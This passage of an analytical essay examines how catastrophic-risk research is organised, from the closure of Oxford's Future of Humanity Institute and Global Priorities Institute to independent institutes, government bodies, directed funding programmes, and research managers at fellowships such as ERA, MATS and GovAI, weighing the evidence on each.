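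These are small offences, but there were more serious problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff said this was badly received, and a faculty might well resent a donor lobbying its superiors. The record contains little of the faculty's side, because its chair declined to speak to Ough and the university answered his detailed questions with its standard statement.

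The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to the same faculty as FHI, worked in the same building and had some of the same funders, yet it kept hiring while FHI couldn't. This is the best evidence that university rules alone were not to blame. Ough describes GPI as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. GPI's managers may also have got on better with the faculty, and one comparison can't separate the two explanations.

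FHI's closure shows that a university can stop a group from spending money it already has, even when its donors are happy and governments are asking for its advice. But universities can house research on human extinction, as Oxford did for almost nineteen years.

FHI's staff evidently valued being part of Oxford. They discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of the colleges or leaving the university, but were reluctant to give up its name. Sandberg lists eight researchers whom the British Parliament invited to give presentations. Nobody knows how many of those invitations depended on Oxford's name, but legislators who can't assess a forecast of human extinction may well rely on the reputation of the university it comes from. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

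FHI's researchers also argued for policies while employed by a university. Several helped write a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and some junior researchers worked temporarily in government. One critic thought FHI had blurred the line between research and activism by the end, and gave the example of a proposal for a national institute for biological security. The critic agreed with the proposal but thought a university shouldn't have produced it.

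### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It said on its home page that it gave priority to projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. Its researchers still sent many of their results to ordinary journals, and published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy* on questions such as how much a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should count. Currie thinks universities reward overly cautious research. A defender of scholarly standards might propose something close to GPI's approach in reply, which was to choose unusual questions and submit the answers to sceptical specialists.

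This approach seems to have helped young researchers build careers. On its closing page, the Global Priorities Institute says it held 20 academic workshops, ran a summer fellowship and trained economics graduates who went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. GPI chose these examples itself, and students who get into such a programme might have done well without it.

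GPI wrote little for particular officials. Its publication list includes a submission to a United Nations report on governing AI and studies of how policymakers respond to evidence, but far more of the list concerns ethics and economic theory. Being at Oxford did not obviously require this balance, since FHI, in the same faculty, did much more policy work.

GPI has not said publicly why it closed. It relied heavily on outside money, including a grant of £2,065,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for its running costs. Open Philanthropy later recommended two more grants worth £2,395,000. Some of this money went through a separate charity instead of directly to Oxford. GPI's departing director acknowledged that funding had become harder to get, but said Open Philanthropy wasn't its only funder. She also said GPI had cut back one fellowship mainly because running it took so much of its researchers'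 time.

GPI offers weaker evidence about universities than FHI does because, without a stated reason for its closure, outsiders can't tell whether the university, the funders or the researchers wanted it to end. It does show that a centre can close even if it publishes in respected journals and stays on workable terms with a faculty.

GPI's closure might be compatible with success. The institute wanted other academics to take up its questions, and its departing director saw the amount of work at other universities as a sign that the subject had matured. Researchers could test this by counting papers on GPI's main topics, before and after July 2025, by people who never worked there or received its support. A sharp fall would suggest that the subject had depended on the institute.

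### How the Cambridge centre built its connections

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge has tried to do both scholarly and policy work. According to a 2019 report to its management board, the economist Partha Dasgupta chaired the board. One of the centre's new researchers also worked with a group at the university's business school, which paid part of her salary, and another had a post at a neighbouring centre on the future of AI. Arrangements like these give other departments a reason to care whether a centre survives, which FHI seems to have lacked.

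The centre also brought in people with government experience. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was to spend about a day a week there, and an adviser from the Australian prime minister's office was to come for four months to help researchers develop policy ideas. Such visitors can tell a researcher, before she spends months on a proposal, that it belongs to a different ministry or that the government has already tried it.

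In about five months, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent advice to bodies set up by the United Nations, the European Union and the American government. The UN panel highlighted five of more than 150 submissions, including the centre's, which researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) helped to write. This is better evidence of influence than a list of letters sent, because the panel made the selection, but it doesn't show that the panel changed a recommendation.

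Some of the centre's other claims are harder to assess. It said its advice had helped influence the EU's ethics guidelines on AI, but didn't identify a passage that had changed. It also noted that the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its business school rankings four days after one of the centre's researchers published a report on them. A newspaper is unlikely to read a report and rethink its methods that quickly, so the review may already have been under way. The same document says Cambridge students set up the parliamentary group for future generations and the centre's researchers mentored them, which is a more modest claim than the one in the university's REF case study.

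### Why GovAI left Oxford

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance. It became FHI's largest team, then left the university in 2021 to become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions. This is FHI's account, but the timing supports it, because the faculty had frozen hiring the year before.

An independent institute can appoint a lawyer or an engineer whether or not she would fit in a philosophy department, and set her salary outside the university's pay scale. It can also pay a contractor to finish a project while officials still need the work. Finding good candidates may still take months, but no outside faculty can veto the appointment.

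GovAI and FHI are unusually comparable because GovAI grew out of FHI. GovAI left the university and published some of the main papers on compute thresholds, while FHI stayed and had to close. But the comparison exaggerates the benefits of leaving, because GovAI worked on a subject that governments suddenly cared about after ChatGPT appeared, and FHI had management problems that a new legal status wouldn't have fixed.

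Independence also removes an outside check on research. A university researcher who wants promotion has to satisfy academics outside her own group, while an institute's managers can decide a report is ready because everyone at the institute agrees with it. They can submit it to a journal or ask outsiders to review it, but they don't have to. An institute could reduce the problem by paying a known sceptic to criticise its main reports and publishing the criticism alongside them.

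An independent institute can take a position on a bill as an organisation. A university centre usually can't speak for its university, though its academics can speak for themselves. Institutes that are British or American charities can argue about policy, but they can't support a candidate for office.

A research group can write for officials from within a university. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington is part of Georgetown University, but much of its work is meant for people in government. Alongside longer reports, it publishes short briefs, data on AI research and English translations of Chinese policy documents. An official who has to respond to a new Chinese regulation within days will get more from a translation than from a journal article published the next year. Academic promotion committees rarely give much credit for translations, so a centre that wants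 to produce them has to employ people whose next job doesn't depend on those committees.

### The cost of depending on a few funders

An institute that leaves a university still has to please its funders, as Green-Lowe's advocacy group found when most large funders turned it down. A funder can influence what an institute studies without forbidding any topic. If one foundation pays most of the salaries, managers will think about what work it might renew.

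Suppose an institute spends £3 million a year, gets £2 million of it from one foundation and has £1.5 million in reserve. If the foundation withdraws and the institute doesn't cut its spending, the reserve will last nine months. Many research projects take longer than that, so the director would have to start laying off staff almost immediately.

Adding a second donor helps an institute only if the two donors are unlikely to withdraw together. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year and their decisions are independent, the institute has a 4% chance of losing both. If they always leave together, the chance is still 20%. Funders of research on catastrophic risks often know one another and share the same ideas, so the actual chance is probably somewhere in between.

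Funding for the field can disappear quickly, as it did in 2022. Ough describes FHI staff and their neighbours travelling back and forth that summer to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large donations to protect humanity's long-term future. His business collapsed that autumn, and his fraud damaged the reputation of people and organisations associated with him.

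University centres face much of the same risk. Between 2005 and 2016, FHI got 60% of its money from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. Later it depended mainly on Open Philanthropy. FHI deliberately offered its researchers contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that only about 30% of people received an extension. A professor with a permanent post can keep studying an unpopular risk after a donor loses interest, but most researchers at these centres never had such a post.

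Sandberg advises institutes to value long-term funding with few restrictions over large sums. FHI's history supports this advice, since its largest grant came when it couldn't hire enough people to spend it. A foundation could promise an institute five years of funding and give two years' notice before stopping. The institute would then have time to find another funder, and its researchers could publish an unwelcome result without risking next year's salary.

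### Working for the government

Researchers inside a government are closest to its decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the country's science and technology department, studies the dangers of advanced AI and tests the models that companies develop. An official drafting a rule on AI testing can ask a colleague who has run a test whether it works. The institute's findings also have an obvious route into policy. This matters because the American cities in DellaVigna and colleagues' study mostly adopted results that fitted something they were already doing.

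Ministers decide what a government institute is for, and they can change its priorities after an election. Its staff can tell a minister privately that a policy won't work, but as civil servants they can't campaign against it. Some of what they learn may also be secret, because a company supplied it in confidence or because it would help someone do harm. Outside specialists then can't check all the evidence, so the institute needs critics within government who are allowed to see it.

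A government can also pay outside researchers to work on broad problems it chooses. The AI Security Institute does this through the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers propose their own approaches and can stay in their universities or companies, so the government gets their help without having to recruit them on civil service salaries.

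### How a programme director works

Some funders give one person much more control. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, appoints programme directors to pursue ambitious technical goals. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop ways to guarantee mathematically what an AI system will do in a particular setting. For example, engineers might describe how an electricity grid works, state which conditions would be dangerous, and require a proof that the AI controlling the grid will avoid them. The proof relies on the engineers' description, so a danger they left out could still occur.

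In a conventional grant competition, researchers propose their own projects and a panel of specialists ranks them. The winners usually keep their funding for the whole grant period unless something goes badly wrong. In a directed programme, the director first decides what the programme should produce. She divides that goal into parts, looks for teams that could deliver each part, and funds several approaches when nobody knows which will work. She follows their progress and can end a project, change its aims or move its money to another team.

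Whether this lowers the cost per success depends on how well the director spots failures. Suppose ten projects would each cost £1 million a year for three years, and two of them would eventually succeed. Funding them all to the end costs £30 million, or £15 million per success. If the director keeps only four after the first year, the total falls to £18 million. If she has an 80% chance of keeping each of the two good projects, she can expect 1.6 successes at about £11 million each. But if she chooses at random, she can expect only 0.8, at more than £22 million each.

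With these invented numbers, stopping projects is worthwhile only if the director has more than a 60% chance of keeping each good one. This is hard when an unusual idea may look worst in its first year. She can improve her chances by agreeing with each team beforehand on what result would justify continuing, and by having specialists who aren't competing for the money check the result.

Currie's objection to explicit goals also applies to directed programmes. Such a programme may allow stranger methods than a panel would, because a researcher has to convince only the director rather than every panel member. But a director with a mistaken goal can waste the whole budget, while a panel that funds many unrelated ideas will probably fund something useful by chance.

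Directed funding suits problems whose solutions people would recognise. Reuel and colleagues found that governments had no way to verify whether a company was carrying out a large training run. A programme director could set a target for a tool to do this, fund rival designs and test them on real hardware. Setting a target for research on which catastrophic risks deserve the most attention would be much harder, because researchers disagree about what would count as an answer.

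The programme's money can also affect what researchers say in public. A university professor with a project grant is free to criticise the programme's goal, but she may hesitate if the director will decide next month whether to continue her project. An outside panel could hear appeals when a director stops a project, though it would have to work quickly or the programme would lose its main advantage.

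### Bodies that introduce officials to researchers

The Centre for Science and Policy, a knowledge broker at Cambridge, runs a fellowship programme through which civil servants meet researchers, including staff of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The civil servants can bring problems from their own jobs, so conversations start with what they need to know rather than with a paper an academic wants to promote.

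Several British universities tried to develop this kind of work through Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE), which ran from 2020 to 2024. The Institute for Government says Research England gave the project £3.9 million and partner universities added £6 million. CAPE tried and evaluated different ways to connect academics with policymakers, and a network of more than 120 institutions has since taken up its lessons. This shows that universities found the lessons useful, but not how many officials made a different decision because of an introduction or a fellowship.

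CAPE was one of many such efforts. Researchers who mapped the field in 2022 found at least 46 university bodies for policy engagement in Britain, and universities have set up more since. The Institute for Government partly blames competition between universities for the overlap between these bodies, and warns that some schemes may mainly promote a particular academic or institution.

The Centre for Science and Policy now leads the Evidence Exchange, an attempt to simplify this that started in 2026 with £3.75 million of public research money. It is meant to show officials across the country opportunities to work with researchers, and it also plans joint workshops on policy problems. A shared entry point should save officials time, but knowledge brokers had no effect on average in the Canadian trial, which is a reason to measure more than the number of meetings.

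A fellowship with more suitable applicants than places could choose between them by lottery. A year later, a reviewer who didn't know who had won places could read policy papers by both the fellows and the unsuccessful applicants, and check whether the fellows had used better evidence or considered different options. The organisers could also ask each official, before the fellowship began, what she expected to recommend. This evaluation would cost little compared with the programmes themselves, although it would miss the benefit of an introduction that proved useful only five years later.

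Brokers have good reason not to campaign. If a broker publicly attacks a minister's AI bill, her officials may stop coming to its meetings. Critical researchers will stop trusting it if it always supports the government. The people it introduces can still take whatever position they like.

The table compares the usual arrangements, though a centre like the one at Georgetown combines features of more than one.

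| Form | Who chooses the questions? | Who judges the work? | How fast can it hire? | Who can speak for or against a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Researchers, within the limits of their grants | Journals, other academics and funders | Often slowly, through university procedures | Individual academics, but rarely the university |
| Independent institute | Its managers and researchers, with an eye on funders | Managers, funders and any reviewers they invite | Quickly, if it has the money | The institute and its staff, within charity law |
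| Government institute | Ministers and senior officials | Managers and the officials who use the results | Depends on civil service rules and pay | Ministers in public, staff mostly in private |
| Directed programme | The programme director | The director, with advice from specialists | Existing teams can start once they have a contract | Funded researchers, though criticism may feel risky |
| Brokering body | Mostly the officials who use it | Officials and researchers judge whether a meeting helped | Depends on its host, often a university | The people it introduces, while the broker stays neutral |

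## Research managers and fellowships

Most fellowships in catastrophic risk research are for people who want to become researchers, unlike the Cambridge fellowship for civil servants. They pay newcomers to work on a project for two or three months, with advice from an expert who may have only half an hour a week for each fellow. Many also employ research managers, who help fellows choose, plan and finish their projects but are not their main subject experts.

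A research manager could do a lot to aim research at decisions, because she talks to fellows while they can still change their questions. But she also has a deadline, and the easiest way to show that a fellowship worked is to point to a finished paper.

### How ERA managed its fellows

In the summer of 2023, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran an eight-week fellowship for 24 researchers, with projects on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. Each fellow had a mentor and a research manager. The mentor knew the subject, helped set the project's scope and commented on the results. The manager helped choose the fellow and find the mentor, then tracked progress during the fellowship and dealt with whatever was holding the project up.

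Suppose a fellow applies with a proposal on "AI and nuclear war". The manager, who may know little about nuclear weapons, asks what success would look like, who should be involved, where the fellow could get help and why the findings would matter. After a few rounds of questions, the proposal might become a study of what officers do when an AI warning system and a radar give conflicting readings. The manager can then look for a mentor who knows about early warning.

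Next they work out a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which a project should lead to its intended outcome. This fellow might write that her study will show officers trust the AI too readily, that a defence ministry will read it, and that the ministry will change its training. Her manager can then ask who at the ministry would read it. ERA's managers found a theory of change most helpful when a project changed direction, because they could see which assumption had failed.

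The manager and fellow then met for about an hour a week to review the previous week's tasks, discuss problems and agree on the next goals. This made fellows less likely to assume they could write a whole section in a day. One plan relied on code that turned out not to exist.

Managers also commented on drafts, important emails and faulty code, and introduced fellows to other researchers. Much of their help was less formal, such as reassuring people who felt they didn't deserve their place and talking about careers over coffee. Some fellows considered these conversations the most valuable part of having a manager.

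The managers estimated how long each task took per fellow:

| Task | Before the fellowship | Each week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 2–5 hours | – | – |
| Meeting and preparation | – | 1.5 hours | – |
| Feedback on work | – | 0–0.5 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Discussing ideas and careers | – | 0–1 hour | – |
| Chance conversations and messages | – | 0–1.5 hours | – |

Over eight weeks, this adds up to 15–43 hours per fellow. The range is wide because some fellows had an attentive mentor and wanted to be left alone, while others needed help with almost everything.

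### The same job at GovAI, MATS and Pivotal

GovAI runs two three-month fellowships a year in London, each for 40 to 50 people. Fellows spend two weeks choosing a project and ten carrying it out. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a job advert with a September 2026 deadline, the manager makes sure fellows set clear goals and get support with their projects and job searches. A supervisor has the main responsibility for feedback on the work.

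GovAI also has an applied track for projects other than traditional research. The advert gives no examples, but a fellow might draft guidance for a regulator or organise a workshop for officials. On a research track, she would probably feel pressure to turn either into a paper.

MATS starts with a 12-week programme, and the strongest fellows can continue for another six to twelve months. By default, fellows meet their mentors for half an hour a week to discuss research, and a research manager helps with nearly everything else. Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager there in 2025 after ten years in financial technology, describes the work in *About my Job*. Holmes helped fellows plan experiments, prepare for meetings with mentors and apply for jobs. With some fellows, Holmes did little more than check on progress each week.

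MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists four kinds of expertise that a manager might bring: theory, engineering, management and communication. A manager with expertise in theory can advise on research directions and on how a project is meant to have an effect. One with expertise in communication can help fellows present their work to influential audiences. MATS managers can also join a research team in a supporting role, and some have co-authored conference papers.

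Pivotal Research, another London fellowship, changed the order of the first steps in 2025. *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* explains that the fellowship selects mentors first, and applicants then apply to work with particular ones. The mentor has usually thought about which questions are worth answering, so the manager has less to do at the proposal stage. But a fellow who takes up a mentor's question gets less practice in finding her own.

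### Can one person look after fifteen fellows?

In February 2026, GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* listed a load of around 15 fellows per manager. The September advert put it at 10 to 15. GovAI doesn't say how long the weekly meetings last, but ERA's figures suggest what the workload could be. If each fellow takes 1.5 hours a week for a meeting and preparation, 15 fellows would take 22.5 hours, not counting time spent reading drafts. If every fellow needed about 4.5 hours a week, as ERA's most demanding fellows do, the total would be 67.5 hours.

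Holmes's estimate for MATS is similar. Each fellow takes a meeting of about 30 minutes and another hour of follow-up, which includes reading drafts, so 15 fellows also take 22.5 hours. A full-time manager with no other duties could handle that, but GovAI's managers also interview applicants, recruit supervisors and run workshops.

Part-time managers may have even less time. *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, a spring 2026 listing that seems to be for ERA, offers 5 to 20 hours a week for overseeing five to eight projects. At ERA's 2023 rate, even five projects would take 7.5 hours a week.

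A manager who runs out of time will probably drop tasks without deadlines. Fellows have to present their work on a fixed date, so she will make time for a draft of the presentation. Nobody will notice that week if she doesn't look for an official who could use the result.

### Do managers aim at decisions or at completion?

Research managers make fellows think about what their work is for. ERA held a workshop on theories of change in the first week. Holmes made a conscious effort to challenge fellows' theories of change and conclusions, and thought that being too supportive early on could lead someone to run uninformative experiments. ERA also invited speakers with experience at NATO and the Cabinet Office, so fellows could meet people who knew how governments make decisions.

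But much of the role is getting projects finished. MATS asks managers to "drive AI safety research projects from conception to completion". An ERA manager's agenda for the second week covers the upcoming midpoint presentation, the fellow's goals, open discussion and next steps. It has no item on who might use the research. Most of the introductions that ERA describes were to other researchers.

The programmes also advertise themselves through publications. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026) says that by the end of the longer programme, fellows typically have at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference and have secured their next job, grant or place to study. CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, an advert from a similar programme in Massachusetts, lists workshop and conference papers from the programme's first summer fellowship. Career advice for researchers considering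 a few months as a manager suggests a CV line saying that they managed five teams, which had three papers accepted at ICML, a large AI conference.

In technical AI safety, a good paper is sometimes the best way to reach the people who decide, and in those cases none of this matters much. Engineers at AI companies read conference papers, and Charbel-Raphaël uses an experimental paper in all his presentations to policymakers. A fellow has to finish her experiment to help either group.

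Conference papers are a worse target for work on governance. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. Interviewees thought a placement in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank was far more useful for people going into policy than a policy project done in isolation. Many technically strong candidates didn't know how Congress differs from the executive branch or which agencies exist. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance, but the recommendation fits the evidence for the value of personal contact from California's legislators and the congressional trial. A research manager could spend her time finding hosts for such placements, which would change the job considerably.

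When hiring, interviewees also relied less on publications than fellows might expect. For them, the best evidence was having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. A fellow who spends her last month getting a paper through review might do better to work with someone at the organisation she wants to join.

ERA could fairly answer that it was trying to produce researchers. Its fellowship was meant to teach people about catastrophic risks and let them find out whether research suited them, which is close to Dafoe's field-building model. By that standard, a project can succeed even if no official reads it, but publication isn't a good measure of success either.

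A manager could shift the emphasis with little extra work. In the second week, she could ask each fellow to name one person who might use the result. Halfway through the fellowship, the fellow would send that person a page of early findings and ask what was missing. If an official replied that the decision had already been made, the fellow would still have a few weeks to change her question.

### What happened to the fellows?

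ERA surveyed its fellows anonymously after the 2023 programme. A majority replied, though ERA didn't publish the exact number. On average, they rated what they had learned about their subject at 8.4 out of 10 and the research skills they had gained at 7.1. They generally rated research management highly.

ERA acknowledges that less satisfied fellows may have been less likely to reply. This could make a large difference in such a small group. If 13 of the 24 replied and the other 11 would have given a 5 for knowledge, the true average would be about 6.8.

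Some ERA fellows thought their research managers were too junior, though ERA wasn't sure that more senior people would have wanted the job. Some also thought parts of the programme were unprofessional, with urgent last-minute messages. One fellow felt that their manager wasn't very invested in the project, and another said that they and their manager had different levels of ambition for it. Most fellows found it considerably more useful to discuss the content of their research with their mentor than with their manager.

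The problem may be hard to fix because people use the job as a step towards other work. On ERA's *Careers* page, a research manager credits the role with helping him move from applying for fellowships to full-time jobs in AI safety. If managers leave as soon as they are experienced, each new group of fellows will have inexperienced managers.

GovAI reports that around 90% of participants are very likely to recommend its fellowship. Respondents to its last alumni survey said their time there had increased the impact they would have in AI governance by around 40%. GovAI doesn't say how many people replied. Nobody can measure the impact they will have over a career, let alone what it would have been without a three-month fellowship, so the 40% is best read as a sign of enthusiasm.

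Pivotal Research's figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. In its 2025 announcement, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal wrote that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. In a Harvard careers listing for the same fellowship, it gave the figure as 70% of those who applied for an extension. If 10 fellows in a cohort of 20 applied and seven received extensions, that would be 70% of applicants but 35% of the cohort.

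The most detailed evidence is about MATS. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) indexes 31 analyses of the programme's applications, mentors' ratings and alumni. It names no author, but someone working for MATS or closely with it probably wrote the analyses, since they use private application records to plan the next round of selection.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. The analysis covers the 106 whose cohorts had application data. It gives no response rate, but 96 of the 106 came from cohorts for which a separate publication record lists 295 fellows. If that list is complete, the analysis includes about a third of the alumni from those cohorts.

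When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from MATS staff, which would include research managers, though managers might also have contributed to the skills and connections without being mentioned. According to the survey's written summary, respondents named connections and CVs more often than skills, which contradicts its own table.

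The employment figures are harder to trust. In the table, all 18 respondents from one cohort work at a leading AI company, and 94% of the same cohort work at an AI safety organisation. Some people could count as both, but the share at AI safety organisations ranges from 83% to 100% across cohorts in the table, while the range in the summary starts at 50%.

Publications are easier to check. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of those 295 fellows, or 69%, had published at least once since the programme. Survey respondents from the same cohorts reported a similar rate, 64%, so fellows who published more don't seem to have been much more likely to reply. In the newest cohort on record, 12 of 87 had published, but they had had only about six months to do so.

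The analysis describes later publications as a narrow outcome, but the most distant one it can measure. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says that mentors assess fellows during the programme on skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A fellow whose work persuaded a regulator to change a test would get no particular credit for it in either the publication record or the mentors' ratings.

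An independent count covered 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 21% had done at least one other fellowship. ERA seems to prepare people for other programmes, since 20% of its fellows went on to another one, compared with 7% of MATS fellows. By a rough estimate from the same data, about 4.5% of all the fellows had jobs outside safety teams at leading AI companies, where they might be speeding up the technology they were worried about.

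These career paths make it harder to credit any one programme. If someone goes from ERA to GovAI and then into government, both fellowships can count them as a success, much as two universities can claim credit for the same law in the REF. Someone ambitious enough to win both places might also have reached government without either fellowship.

### How to find out whether managers help

None of these surveys and records separates the effect of a research manager from that of the mentor, the stipend or the other fellows, and none measures whether research changed a policy. A programme could test the manager's contribution by randomly assigning some fellows both a mentor and a manager, and others only a mentor. If 60% of fellows would publish without a manager and 75% with one, the trial would need about 150 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS takes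 about 120 fellows at a time, so the trial would need two and a half cohorts.

Policy effects would take longer to detect because they are rarer. If 5% of projects influenced a decision without a manager and 10% did with one, detecting the difference would require about 430 fellows in each group. That is more than seven MATS cohorts, or over eight years of GovAI fellowships, so the programmes would have to pool their results.

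Few programmes would want to leave half their fellows without support, so a trial could give every fellow a manager and test different ways of managing. Each manager would pick half of her fellows at random and ask them to contact a possible user of their research by the halfway point. She would hold the usual meetings with the others. Because the trial compares fellows who share a manager, one exceptionally good manager can't distort the result, although a manager might start giving all her fellows the same advice.

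A year later, an evaluator who didn't know which treatment each fellow had received would contact the people the fellows had hoped to influence and ask whether they had seen the research, what they had done with it and what they would have done without it. For the comparison to be fair, all fellows would need to name these people at the start.

A programme could test the complaint about junior managers in much the same way, by randomly assigning fellows to experienced and inexperienced ones. It could also vary the number of fellows per manager. If fellows did just as well under managers with 15 fellows as under those with eight, the programme could spend the savings on more places.

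### Is the field short of research managers?

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, January 2026) described research management as a "substantial bottleneck". 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, based the post mainly on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. The post adds that his views match what 80,000 Hours hears from other leaders, but doesn't name them.

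The reasons it gives are plausible. A good research manager needs some knowledge of AI safety, management experience and an ability to get on with people. People who care most about AI safety usually want to do research themselves.

But Kidd runs an organisation that employs research managers and would benefit if more people applied. Later repetitions of the claim are not separate evidence for it. For example, the career advice that counts ICML papers cites Kidd to argue that a spell as a manager may do more good than another research project.

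MATS's 23 interviews, however, suggest that research managers aren't the scarcest people. They identified a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Demand was also growing for people who support research, manage projects across organisations and explain technical work to policymakers, a much broader category than research managers. Kidd helped to direct and edit that study too, so it isn't fully independent of his view.

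A comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 study by MATS, quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, as saying that a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. The team wanted someone with research or engineering experience to lead a group of employees, which is a different job from coaching fellows for three months.

GovAI's two adverts are better evidence because they show what an employer did. Between February and September 2026, it raised the advertised salary by more than 10%, from £75,000–95,000 to £83,000–105,000. It also dropped familiarity with AI governance from its list of preferred qualifications. Employers often pay more and ask for less when they can't find people. But GovAI was also growing and had the money to keep growing, so it might have raised salaries anyway. It is also only one employer.

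A shortage of research managers, if there is one, may be easier to solve than a shortage of senior researchers. 80,000 Hours and Holmes think a good research manager doesn't always need deep technical knowledge. Fellowships could therefore recruit project managers and coaches from other industries, as MATS did with Holmes. ERA's fellows disagreed about how much their manager's knowledge mattered, so it would make sense to pair managers from outside the field with fellows whose mentors have plenty of time.

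More managers wouldn't necessarily mean more fellows, though. GovAI already gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, so it isn't short of applicants. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and at that ratio another 15 fellows would require 12 or 13 more mentors as well as a manager. A new manager would expand the programme only if some mentors had spare time, or if the manager's help allowed them to take on more fellows each. MATS could test this by offering extra support to a random half of its mentors and counting how many additional fellows they agree to supervise.
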